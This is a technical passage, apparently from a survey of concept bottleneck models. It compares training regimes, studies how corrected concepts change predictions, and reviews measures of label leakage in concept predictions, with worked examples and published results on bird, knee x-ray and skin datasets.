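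Margeloiu and colleagues ran a second test on the full set of 112 bird concepts. They used an attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, to compare the trained heads with a head that receives true concepts. The concept contributions agreed with an *R*² of 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The joint head therefore differed more from the head given true concepts in how it used them. But the sequential model's *R*² is also well below 1, so much of the disagreement arises even when the concept predictor receives no task gradient.

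They conclude that independent training may be the only regime that produces concepts that are interpretable, sufficient for the model's predictions and open to correction. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with the general argument against leakage, because a head that uses only an incomplete concept set cannot be accurate. He also points out that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain a label that its concepts do not determine. He considers leakage acceptable if correcting a concept still changes the label as it should, which the single-concept experiment does not test.

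### Passing logits or probabilities to the head

A joint model for yes-or-no concepts can give its head logits or probabilities. With probabilities, the task gradient has to pass through the sigmoid on its way back to the logit, and the sigmoid's slope multiplies it:

$$\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \ell}=w\,(q-y)\,p(1-p)$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) has a maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at *p* = 0.9 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. The task loss can therefore change the logit only slowly once the model is confident about a concept. The concept gradient is still λ(*p* − *c*), because the derivative of the cross-entropy loss cancels this factor.

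The balance point changes too. For a true concept of 0, the condition becomes λ*p* = *w*(*y* − *q*)*p*(1 − *p*). If *w*(*y* − *q*) is at most λ, the only solution is *p* = 0, the true value. In the earlier example, with *w*(*y* − *q*) = 0.6 and λ = 1, the concept prediction would move toward 0 instead of settling at 0.6. With logits, even a weak pull shifts the prediction.

That comparison keeps the head's weight at 2, which favors the sigmoid. Between predictions of 0.1 and 0.9, a logit changes by 4.4 and a probability by only 0.8, so a head on probabilities needs a weight about 5.5 times as large to have the same effect on the label. With a weight of 11, *w*(*y* − *q*) is 3.3, and the concept prediction settles at 1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 0.70, which is worse than with logits. The sigmoid protects the concept again only once the label prediction is good. At *q* = 0.95, for example, *w*(*y* − *q*) falls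 to 0.55, and the concept prediction again moves toward 0.

The sigmoid also compresses large logits, as it does in sequential training: logits of −4 and −8 become probabilities of 0.018 and 0.0003, which are nearly the same input to a linear head. The compression does not prevent leakage, since the clothing model that exceeded its limit by 31 points passed probabilities to its head.

When Koh and colleagues switched from logits to probabilities on the bird dataset, the species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224, but interventions worked better. Interventions may have worked less well with logits partly because the researchers had to substitute a stand-in for each logit's true value. They used the 5th or 95th percentile of each concept's logits in the training data, a choice they call arbitrary.

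Koh and colleagues suspected that the sigmoid hampers optimization, and the small factor in the gradient is consistent with this. However, the comparison does not show how well either version can perform at its best. The sigmoid changes how strongly the task loss acts at a given λ, so the best λ may differ between the two versions, and Koh and colleagues did not report a separate search for the version that uses probabilities.

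Probabilities are more convenient than logits when users will correct concepts. Chauhan and colleagues, who study how to choose which concepts to ask an expert about, also pass probabilities to the head in their joint models. If only accuracy without corrections matters, the 2020 result favors logits.

### Learning the concepts before the labels

At the start of joint training, the head has random weights, so the task loss pulls the concepts in arbitrary directions. A developer can avoid this by training the concept predictor first and adding the task loss later. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, call such a schedule hybrid training. They designed it as part of a defense against images that an attacker has altered to change the predicted concepts, but it can be used on its own:

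1. For the first half of the epochs, freeze the head and train the concept predictor on the concept loss alone.
2. For the second half, unfreeze the head and train both parts on the joint loss with a lower learning rate. For birds, the rate drops from 0.01 to 0.005.

The table gives their test errors on unaltered images, averaged over three random seeds. The digit and bird errors are the share of answers that were wrong, and the knee errors are root mean square errors.

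| Regime | Digit task error | Digit concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Sequential | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

On birds, hybrid training falls between sequential and joint training on both measures. Compared with sequential training, it lowers species error by three points and raises concept error by four, while joint training lowers species error by five points and raises concept error by six. On knees, hybrid training's grade error is also in between, but its concept error is no better than joint training's. The digits do not help compare the regimes, because 10 of their 12 concepts indicate which digit the image shows.

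The bird concept errors should be read with some caution. The joint and hybrid models have higher errors than a predictor that always answers "absent", which would have an error of about 0.10. Koh and colleagues had a joint concept error of 0.031 on the same dataset. The concept-loss weight may explain part of the difference. Sinha and colleagues give it as 0.001 and attribute that value to the 2020 paper, where it is 0.01. But the weight does not affect sequential training, where the concept error is also about twice the 2020 figure, so something else must differ too.

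These results do not show that hybrid training is better than plain joint training. Raising λ in a joint model would probably also lower the concept error and raise the task error, and Sinha and colleagues did not compare hybrid training with a joint model tuned to the same concept error.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt hybrid training, since its second half minimizes the same loss as joint training. If that loss had a single minimum and training ran long enough, the starting point would make no difference. The schedule can help only if training stops early or a good starting point leads to a different minimum. Extending the second half would probably bring the model closer to a jointly trained one, so developers who use this schedule should measure concept accuracy during that half as well as at the end.

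Because the head is frozen in the first half, it still has its random initial weights when the second half begins, and its first gradients could disturb concepts that the predictor has just learned. The lower learning rate reduces the damage. Fitting the head to the frozen predictor's output before unfreezing both parts should reduce it further, since the joint phase would then start from a complete sequential model. This extra step takes little compute when the head is a single layer, and it also provides a sequential baseline from the same run.

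A recent model for combined image and text input phases in a different part of the loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains with the task and concept losses from the start and adds a penalty on leakage, whose weight rises smoothly from 0 to its full value over the course of training. The delay keeps the penalty from interfering while the model is first learning the concepts. The method also rescales the concept loss to the size of the task loss, using running averages of both:

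$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda\,\frac{\overline{L_Y}}{\overline{L_C}}$$

If the task loss averages 0.5 and the concept loss 0.05, a nominal λ of 1 becomes an effective weight of 10 on the concept loss. The effective weight changes during training as the two averages change. If the task loss falls faster than the concept loss, it falls too, even though λ is constant.

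## Testing how the model responds to corrected concepts

A jointly trained model can hide label information in its concept predictions without lowering concept accuracy. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value removes that information, which can lower task accuracy if the head relied on it. Comparing task accuracy before and after the replacement can reveal this dependence, and it also estimates how much a radiologist's corrections would improve the grades.

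### How to run the test

Let *S* be the set of concepts to correct. The head then receives

$$\tilde c_j=\begin{cases}c_j & \text{if } j\in S\\ \hat c_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the model returns *f*(*c̃*). The concept predictor does not run again, so correcting one finding leaves the other nine predictions as they were.

1. Measure task accuracy on held-out images with no corrections.
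2. Decide whether to correct concepts one at a time or in groups.
3. Choose an order.
4. Correct the first concept or group in that order, recompute every label, and measure task accuracy again.
5. Correct the next one, keeping the earlier corrections, and continue until every concept has its true value.
6. Plot task accuracy against the number of corrections.

The last point on the curve is the true-concept ceiling for an independent model, but for sequential and joint models it can fall below that ceiling.

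Correcting concepts in groups makes sense when they describe the same property. For example, Koh and colleagues group all the back patterns in the bird dataset, assuming that a person looking at the back gives the pattern in one answer. Shin and colleagues found that correcting groups was generally less effective than correcting single concepts for the same number of corrections, probably because concepts in the same group overlap. Correcting a group may still take a person less time, so the label on the plot's horizontal axis should specify concepts or groups. The axis can also show labelling effort. For chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues assigned each concept 1, 3 or 10 units, depending on how hard it was to label, and plotted performance against the total.

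The order matters a great deal. For knees, Koh and colleagues corrected each finding separately on validation data, ranked the findings by how much the grades improved, and used that ranking for every test image. For birds, they picked groups at random. An order can also depend on the image. Shin and colleagues tried correcting the most uncertain concept first, meaning the one with a probability closest to 0.5. They also tried ranking concepts by the expected change in the predicted label:

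$$s_j=(1-\hat c_j)\,D\big(\hat y_{c_j=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_j\,D\big(\hat y_{c_j=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score weights each possible answer's effect on the label by that answer's predicted probability.

On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. Curves from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same correction order. Computing the scores for 112 concepts requires 226 runs of the head, which take about 7 milliseconds in total, while CUB's annotators needed about 0.7 seconds per concept.

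The best order for correcting concepts can also depend on the training regime. One of Shin and colleagues' rules is to correct the concept expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most. With sequential training, and with joint training on logits, this rule did worse than a random order on CUB. A comparison of regimes should therefore include a random order and at least one other order.

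### Why the regimes respond differently

In the made-up example of the tilted x-rays, the grade equals the true narrowing on the inner side. The independent head returns the predicted narrowing on that side, while the sequential head returns 0.89 *ĉ*₁ − 0.44 *ĉ*₂, which compensates for the tilt. The table gives the mean squared error in the grade after each correction.

| Narrowing corrected | Independent head | Sequential head |
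|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Inner side | 0 | 0.11 |
| Outer side | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0.06 |

The sequential head is better before any correction but worse once the radiologist corrects the inner side. When both values are true, there is no tilt to compensate for, but the head still subtracts part of the outer value. Correcting only the outer side more than doubles the head's error, because the head can't infer the tilt from the true outer value, and the tilt still distorts the inner prediction.

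A head can also learn to ignore a concept that the predictor gets wrong, so correcting that concept has little effect. Skirzyński and colleagues caused this deliberately by constraining the head's weight to zero for robot knees, which their detector could not recognize. Accuracy before corrections rose, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to between 1 and 2. Training can push a sequential head toward something similar without any constraint, because the head learns from the unreliable predictions.

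With joint training, corrections can also remove the label information hidden in distorted concept predictions.

### What to write into a logit

If the head takes logits as input, a corrected concept's true value of 0 or 1 has to be replaced with a logit. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of that concept's training logits if the concept was absent and to the 95th percentile if it was present.

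These two values are not equally typical of the photographs they represent. The average concept is present in about a tenth of the photographs, so if the predictor ranks them well, the 95th percentile is a typical logit for a photograph with the concept, while the 5th percentile is an extreme one for a photograph without it. The rarest concepts are present in only ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs. Their 95th percentile falls near the boundary between photographs with and without the concept, so a correction to "present" may insert a logit that affects the head like an uncertain prediction. Using the median logit of the training photographs with the concept, and the median of those without it, would avoid both problems.

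The choice also affects comparisons between regimes. In the 2020 bird experiment, the independent head received the same 0s and 1s it had seen in training, while the sequential and joint heads received percentiles. A difference between their curves could therefore come from the training regime or from the stand-ins. The joint model responded better with probabilities, which suggests that the stand-ins were partly responsible. The knee models need no stand-ins, so their comparison avoids this ambiguity.

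A control can separate the two effects. Skirzyński and colleagues repeat the corrections but write in the model's own answers, which are its predicted probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without corrections, $A_{\text{own}}$ the accuracy with the model's own answers and $A_S$ the accuracy with true values, then

$$A_S-A_0=(A_{\text{own}}-A_0)+(A_S-A_{\text{own}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of overwriting the prediction, and the second is the effect of having better values.

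They ran this control on robots, using a model with an independently trained head and Label-Free CBM, which gets its concepts from pretrained networks and receives percentiles as corrections. Replacing the independent model's concept scores with its own answers left its accuracy unchanged, while replacing them with true values raised accuracy by 25.4 points on the corrected robots. For Label-Free CBM with concepts written by a language model, both replacements lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, so the whole loss came from overwriting the scores.

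*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model with unbounded concept scores. A correction adds an offset, based on the 90th percentile of the positive scores, to the score of every concept labeled as present. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, while a control edit that did not match the image's concepts gave 81.1%. The gain therefore depends on which scores are raised. The matching edit fixed 41% of the model's mistakes and changed 2.7% of its correct answers, but a curve of average accuracy would show only the net effect.

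*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests models with both true and deliberately wrong concept values. A head that relies on the concepts should do better with true values and worse with wrong ones, while the performance of a model that gets its answer by another route should change little. The paper treats the result as a measure of responsiveness and cautions against reading it as a direct measurement of leakage.

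### The 2020 results on knees and birds

On the knee x-rays, correcting just two findings reduced the root mean square error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues also found that the independent model was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models without corrections, but was the best of the three when all ten findings were corrected. This is the same pattern as in the tilted x-ray example, and stand-in values cannot explain it.

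A later paper by Margeloiu and colleagues reprints the 2020 curves with a caption that ranks the joint and sequential models above the independent one. The paper's text ranks them below it, and the original results support that ranking.

As a control, Koh and colleagues trained another joint model with a concept-loss weight of 0.01 instead of 1. Replacing its concept predictions with the true findings slightly increased the error. Its ten concept outputs no longer matched the findings closely enough for a radiologist's values to work in their place as inputs to the head.

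Models whose head was a single linear layer instead of the usual three-layer network graded about as well before corrections but improved less with them. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. For the independent model, one likely reason is that if the grade is not a linear function of the findings, a linear head is less accurate even when given the true findings. Errors in the predicted findings can hide this limit until someone corrects them. Developers who expect frequent corrections should therefore compare heads on true concepts as well as predicted ones.

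Most of the "true" findings came from a single radiologist, so the curves are a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone. Koh and colleagues note that confirming this would require studies with people.

On the bird task, the independent model again responded better to corrections than the sequential and joint models. A large gain required several groups of corrections, partly because many of the randomly chosen groups were irrelevant to the bird in the photograph.

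### Later comparisons of the regimes

Shin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with more data, correcting the concepts in several orders. Independently trained models generally responded best to corrections on CUB and on the paper's synthetic datasets.

The results were more extreme on SkinCon, a dataset of skin disease photographs. Corrections lowered the independent model's error, but it stayed high because the 22 concepts limit how well the model can predict the disease. Corrections raised the error of the sequential model and of joint models with either logits or probabilities, whatever the correction order. Shin and colleagues tried concept-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 for the joint models, and corrections did not reduce the error at any of them. The joint models had low error before any corrections, so their concept predictions probably carried information about the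 disease that the 22 concepts do not contain. Replacing those predictions with the true values would then remove that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar contrast in 2026 with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The independent model started from a low accuracy but improved as he corrected more concepts, while a joint model with logits did not improve. Such joint models do not necessarily fail this way with the complete concept set, so a good curve on the full CUB benchmark is weak evidence that a model with fewer concepts will also respond well to corrections. Developers should run the test with the concepts they intend to use.

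A model can perform worse with some of its concepts corrected than with none or all of them. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports pronounced dips in performance partway through the corrections for joint models with probabilities. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a model that improves when every concept is corrected can get worse when only some are. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also finds that correcting several concepts can increase the error of standard models. However, all the methods it compares responded almost identically on the animal photographs of AWA2, where every model's concepts carried little irrelevant information.

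Skirzyński and colleagues also compare two models on real images. One has a head trained on human concept annotations, and the other is Label-Free CBM. The first dataset, Derm7pt, contains close-up photographs of skin lesions in which clinicians annotated seven concepts, and the task is to recognize melanoma. The second contains the first 25 bird species of CUB, with all 312 attributes as the crowdworkers originally labeled them.

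| Data | Model | No corrections | A few corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | Independent, annotated concepts | 69.0% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | Label-Free CBM | 69.7% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | Independent, annotated concepts | 39.6% | 42.5% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species | Label-Free CBM | 84.8% | 83.3% | 44.5% |

"A few" means up to two concepts for skin lesions and up to ten for birds. On the birds, Label-Free CBM is 45 points ahead before correction and 26 points behind after it. This fits the general pattern, since its head learns from predicted concepts, but the two models also get their concepts from different sources. The bird figures come from a single training run.

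### Invisible concepts and majority-voted labels

In some of the bird photographs, a feature to be corrected is hidden. Many experimenters set the concept for that feature to 0, so the head receives the same input as if the feature were absent. If a black tern's wings are hidden, for example, "black wings" is set to 0 even though the species has them.

Shin and colleagues tested corrections on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. When they set invisible concepts to 0, the error kept rising as they corrected more concepts, and it reached more than seven times its original value. Keeping the model's predictions for invisible concepts avoids this. It is unclear which rule produced the 2020 bird curves, because Koh and colleagues describe leaving invisible concepts alone in their main text but setting them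 to 0 in their appendix.

On CUB, setting each concept by majority vote within a species makes corrections look more useful than they are. The "true" value of a concept is the usual value for the species, so the experimenter has to know the species to supply it. Each correction therefore reveals part of the answer, which is why correcting all 112 concepts brings the error to zero.

For an unusual bird, the concept value supplied as a correction may contradict the photograph. In Shin and colleagues' example of black terns with white underparts, a correction helps the model name the bird only if it changes the underparts to black, whereas an expert describing what she sees would change them to white.

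When Shin and colleagues trained without the vote, using the original annotations of each photograph, correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the error. Even when they used the true values to fix the largest mistakes first, the error began to rise after about ten corrections.

An informal experiment compared all three regimes on CUB without majority voting. The joint model was by far the most accurate before corrections, identifying about 70% of the birds, but corrections also hurt it most, and it identified about 15% with every concept replaced. The sequential model fell from about 40% to 30%, and the independent model reached about 50% with every concept replaced. These figures are approximate, but they rank the regimes in the order expected from the other experiments.

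The curve can fall even when the head uses its concepts well. With per-image annotations, Saralajew and colleagues' joint model was about 20 points more accurate than any head trained on true concepts. Correcting every concept in that joint model would almost certainly lower its accuracy, even if its head were as good as any of those trained on true concepts. Drawing the true-concept ceiling on the same plot helps explain the drop. If the curve ends near the ceiling, the head uses the true concepts about as well as possible, and the drop reflects information that the concepts lack. If it ends well below, the head handles true concepts badly.

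The gain on 25 species in the table above is consistent with these results. With fewer species to separate and almost three times as many attributes, even noisy annotations can be enough to identify most birds.

### Correctors who make mistakes

Most experiments take corrections from the dataset, so the simulated expert never makes a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues compared these perfect corrections with two fallible sources on their robot task: a simulated expert that was correct 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that was shown each picture and was correct about 80% of the time overall. The bottleneck model had an independently trained head and used the seven concepts in the labeling rule.

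| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect answers | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With perfect answers, accuracy stays near its maximum after the first correction. With the simulated expert, accuracy is higher after one correction than after three, and higher after three than after seven. A correction makes a concept more accurate on average only if the expert is more reliable on that concept than the predictor. The first correction usually goes to a concept that the model predicts poorly, but later ones increasingly overwrite good predictions.

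The language model's corrections did not help, even though it was about as accurate overall as the simulated expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it did no better than chance, and knees needed correction most often. When the researchers gave it the expert's answers on knees alone, accuracy after one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. Giving the expert the language model's answers on knees lowered the expert's result from 88.6% to 84.0%. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its corrections will help.

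The bird curves are doubtful for the same reason. The 2020 concept predictors got fewer than four of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph on average. An expert who was right 80% of the time and replaced every value would get about 22 wrong. The original crowdworkers disagree with the species-level labels on about 18% of image-concept pairs, or roughly 20 concepts per photograph. If one of them corrected every concept from the photograph alone, the head would probably receive worse values than the model had predicted.

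A more realistic test would corrupt some of the true values before writing them in, using error rates measured separately for each concept. When two annotators have labeled the same images, those rates can be roughly estimated from how often they disagree. This isn't possible for bone spurs in the knee data, because only one radiologist read them.

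## Checking what else the concept predictions carry

Suppose a model must distinguish four equally common bird species using a single concept, "black wings". Species A and B lack black wings, and C and D have them. The concept predictor outputs 0.05 for every photograph of A, 0.30 for B, and 0.90 for C and D. Every prediction falls on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. With the true concept, a head can get at most half of the photographs right, by naming one species from each pair. With these predictions, the head can get 75% right, because they also separate A from B.

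If someone corrects the concept, the head receives 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D. A head that predicts A at 0.05 and C at 0.90 will most likely still predict them at 0 and 1, which gives 50% accuracy. The intervention curve then ends at the true-concept ceiling, as it would for a model without leakage. In a bottleneck with one number per concept, the end of the curve depends only on the head, because the corrections have replaced every concept prediction.

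The drop from 75% to 50% is still a warning here, but the drop can disappear when the concept set is complete. Suppose a second concept, "white tail", separates A from B and C from D, but the predictor often gets it wrong. The head can compensate for these errors by using the leaked difference in the wing values. If the head also responds correctly to true tail values, correcting both concepts raises accuracy to 100%, and the curve looks excellent despite the leakage.

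Espinosa Zarlenga gives a real example from the bird task with 22 concepts. He added 500 unnamed activations to one model's bottleneck and trained the model to respond well to corrections. It ranks the concepts about as well as an independently trained model (an area under the ROC curve of 93.65% against 93.90%) and has a better intervention curve. The only hint of leakage on the curve is that the model is more accurate after several corrections than the independent model is after all 22.

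Parisini and colleagues describe intervention tests as having "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity" for leakage. A bad result is therefore strong evidence of leakage, but a good result does little to rule it out.

### Two leakage scores

A more direct check compares the information in the predicted concepts with the information in the true ones. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *b*) is the average reduction in uncertainty about *b* from learning *a*, measured here in bits. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label.

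Parisini and colleagues define one score for extra information about the label and another for extra information that two predicted concepts have about each other. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, which adopts both, gives definitions equivalent to these:

$$\text{label score}_i=\frac{\max\{I(y;\hat c_i)-I(y;c_i),\;0\}}{H(y)}$$

$$\text{interconcept score}_{ij}=\frac{\max\{I(\hat c_j;\hat c_i)-I(c_j;c_i),\;0\}}{\sqrt{H(\hat c_j)\,H(\hat c_i)}}$$

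The paper calls the first concept-task leakage (CTL) and the second inter-concept leakage (ICL).

The label score for the four species takes four steps.

1. Four equally likely species give *H*(*y*) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
2. The true concept divides the species into two equal halves, so *I*(*c*; *y*) = 1 bit.
3. The prediction takes three values, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Since the species determines the prediction, *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) equals the entropy of the prediction, which is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.
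4. The score is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25.

If the predictor also separated C from D, the score would reach 0.5, its maximum for this concept. If the predictor output 0.30 for only half of the photographs of B and 0.05 for the rest, the score would fall to about 0.08. Passing on 0 or 1 instead of the probability would reduce the score to zero.

The size of the difference between predictions doesn't affect the score. Outputs of 0.05 and 0.06 for A and B would give the same score as 0.05 and 0.30, if the estimate is precise enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.06.

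The label score subtracts two amounts of information even if they concern different things. Suppose the output were 0.1 for A and C and 0.9 for B and D. It would carry 1 bit of information about the species and none about wings, yet the label score would be zero. Any evaluation should also include concept accuracy, which would reveal this failure because it would be only 50%.

The made-up example of the tilted x-rays shows why the interconcept score is useful. The tilt adds the same error to the predicted narrowing on both sides of the knee, and only the inner side determines the grade. The label score is zero for both predictions because the inner one carries less information about the grade than the true finding does, and the outer one carries none. But the shared error gives the two predictions a squared correlation of 0.1, although the true findings are independent. For normally distributed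 values, this is −½ log₂(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.08 bits of extra shared information. The shared error also led the sequential head to subtract part of the outer value.

Definitions of interconcept leakage differ, however. Espinosa Zarlenga compares each predicted concept with the *true* value of another concept. The tilted x-rays have no leakage by that definition, because the tilt is unrelated to the true findings.

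### Equal accuracy but different responses to corrections

To compare leakage with behavior, Parisini and colleagues also define an intervention score:

$$S_{\text{int}}=A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{all}}$$

*A*_true is the true-concept ceiling, and *A*_all is the model's task accuracy with all of its concept predictions replaced by true values. A score of zero means the head uses the true concepts as well as the reference head does.

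They then looked for pairs of models with nearly equal concept and task scores. On TabularToy, a table of numbers computed from hidden variables, one model in the pair had an intervention score of 0.000 and the other 0.301. On dSprites, a set of small pictures of flat shapes, the scores were 0.000 and 0.139. On 3dshapes, which shows solid objects in a colored room, they were 0.000 and 0.674. Given the ceiling of 1.000 that these datasets have in their original form, the 3dshapes model that scored 0.674 would get only about a third of the answers right with every concept corrected. Someone choosing between the two 3dshapes models by concept and task accuracy could easily have picked it.

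The label score helps to distinguish such models. Its correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. The label score is useful because computing it requires only a table of predicted concepts, true concepts and labels, but at the lower end of that range it cannot replace correcting the concepts and measuring the result.

The correlation can't be perfect, because the scores measure what information is present, while the intervention score depends on how the head uses it. Skirzyński and colleagues found a large difference between the two in a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector. They left some foot types out of the training pictures of robots. A probe trained on the vectors of robots with those unseen feet told pointed feet from flat ones 99% of the time. Probes trained on the familiar foot types, as the model's own head was, got between 30%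 and 90% right on the same robots. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that a head trained on familiar feet couldn't reliably use.

A low leakage score is reassuring only if the label depends on the concept predictions. When Skirzyński and colleagues computed both leakage scores for four architectures, in a single training run, one model scored near zero only because it predicts the label directly from the image, so its concept predictions don't need to carry extra information about the label.

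### Causes other than the concept-loss weight

A small λ increases leakage in joint training. Parisini and colleagues isolate three other causes, and a developer can check for each before training a joint model.

One reason concept predictions can carry extra information is that each value can express too much. A hard concept carries at most one bit, while a probability can take many values and a vector can hold more. Converting logits to probabilities removes no information because the sigmoid is reversible, but thresholding removes some. Thresholding matters most for sequential and joint training. A developer who wants to keep probabilities because they express uncertainty can do so with less risk if the head is trained independently.

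Missing concepts also cause leakage. Removing concepts increased leakage in eight of the nine classes of model that Parisini and colleagues tested. If the ceiling is far below the accuracy of an unconstrained model, a joint model will probably close part of the gap through leakage. Independent training keeps the head from learning to use leaked information, but it lowers accuracy.

The remaining cause is easier to overlook. A head that is too simple for the task increased leakage in seven of the nine classes, even though no concept was missing. The two-toned birds show how this can happen. The label is "yes" when exactly one of the wings and tail is black, and the four combinations are equally common. A linear head on true concepts gets at most three of the four right. A joint model can do better by distorting the concepts to suit the head:

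| Black parts | Two-toned? | Predicted wings, tail | Sum of predictions | Sum of true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail only | Yes | 0.45, 1 | 1.45 | 1 |
| Wings only | Yes | 1, 0.45 | 1.45 | 1 |
| Both | No | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 | 2 |

A head that outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.3 gets every bird right from the predictions, and concept accuracy is 100%. When someone corrects both concepts, the head gets only the first row right, so label accuracy falls from 100% to 25%. The intervention score against a linear reference head is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The label score for each concept is 1, the highest possible value. The predicted wing value determines the label, even though the true wing color alone gives no information about it.

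A small neural network would have learned the rule from the true concepts without the distortion. If a flexible head has a clearly higher ceiling than a linear one, a joint or sequential model should use it. People often choose a linear head because its weights are easy to read, but those weights are misleading if the concepts have shifted to make up for the head's limits. With independent training, a head that is too simple produces a visibly low ceiling.

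### How much of the image the predictor uses

All three causes come from experiments on synthetic data. Saralajew and colleagues found another cause on the bird photographs by varying how much of the image the concept predictor can use. They included BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square patch of the image. For each model, they froze the concept scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from those scores alone.

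| Patch width | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The first four models weren't trained on the species labels themselves, so sequential training would freeze their concept predictors. When the predictor had access to the whole image, its concept scores supported 72% species accuracy, about twice the 37.5% supported by the true per-image annotations. Limiting the predictor to 33-pixel patches brought species accuracy close to 37.5%. Adding the task loss then raised species accuracy by 12 points and lowered concept accuracy by almost 20. The table doesn't show exactly how much the surrounding image contributes, because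 smaller patches also make the concepts themselves harder to predict, and swapping backbones changes more than the patch size.

Whether the 72% counts as leakage depends on which concept labels the scores are compared with. These models learned from species-level labels, which identify the species perfectly, so the scores contain less species information than those labels do. But they contain far too much if the comparison is with what an annotator recorded for each photograph.

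A concept predictor that works on local patches can still use the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each concept's score peaked near the matching body part. In the model trained on species-level labels, 80% of head concepts did, but only 18% of body concepts did, and the scores for body concepts often peaked on the head. Training on per-image annotations changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Someone who corrects a body concept after looking at the bird's body may therefore be replacing a value that the model predicted from the head.

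### Measuring leakage with classifiers

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* asks how much the predicted concepts add for someone who already has all the true ones:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

To estimate this leakage, the method trains one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. Each classifier's average log loss on held-out data estimates one of the two entropies, and the difference between the losses estimates the leakage. In the four-species example, the losses would be 1 bit and 0.5 bits, so the measure gives 0.5 bits, the same as the numerator of the label score.

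The two measures disagree in other cases. For the output that grouped A with C and B with D, the label score is zero, but the classifier-based measure is a full bit, because the output supplies exactly the label information that the true concept lacks. The classifier-based measure can also detect label information spread over several concepts, since it uses them all at once, while the label score is computed for one concept at a time.

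This measure can't detect leakage when the concept set is complete. If the true concepts already determine the label, the predictions can't add any information about it, so the measure is zero for every model. This is the case for the two-toned birds, where the label score was 1 and corrections ruined the model, and for the standard version of CUB. The two scores of Parisini and colleagues are the better choice for a complete set, while both kinds of measure are worth computing for an incomplete one.

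The evidence for the classifier-based measure comes almost entirely from synthetic data. The experiments used artificial "predicted" concepts with a controlled amount of extra information, or leakage, and covered 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts and two noise levels. The estimates generally fell as leakage fell, and they were steadier with larger datasets and less noise. Of the three types of classifier, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A random forest was the least reliable and often gave negative estimates, although the true amount of information can't be negative. The only test on trained models was preliminary and used joint training on synthetic data.

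Negative values can occur because each loss overestimates the corresponding entropy. The second classifier has more inputs and can overfit more, so its loss may exceed that of the first. Calibrating both classifiers reduces the problem, and training them on more data should too.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a related check that doesn't require estimating entropy. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It then trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values, and compares the classifiers' F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall). If the predictions of nearly irrelevant concepts do much better than the true values, they carry other information. The paper's example is a model that classifies people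 as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) also focuses on irrelevant concepts and proposes a metric for how much they contribute to a decision.

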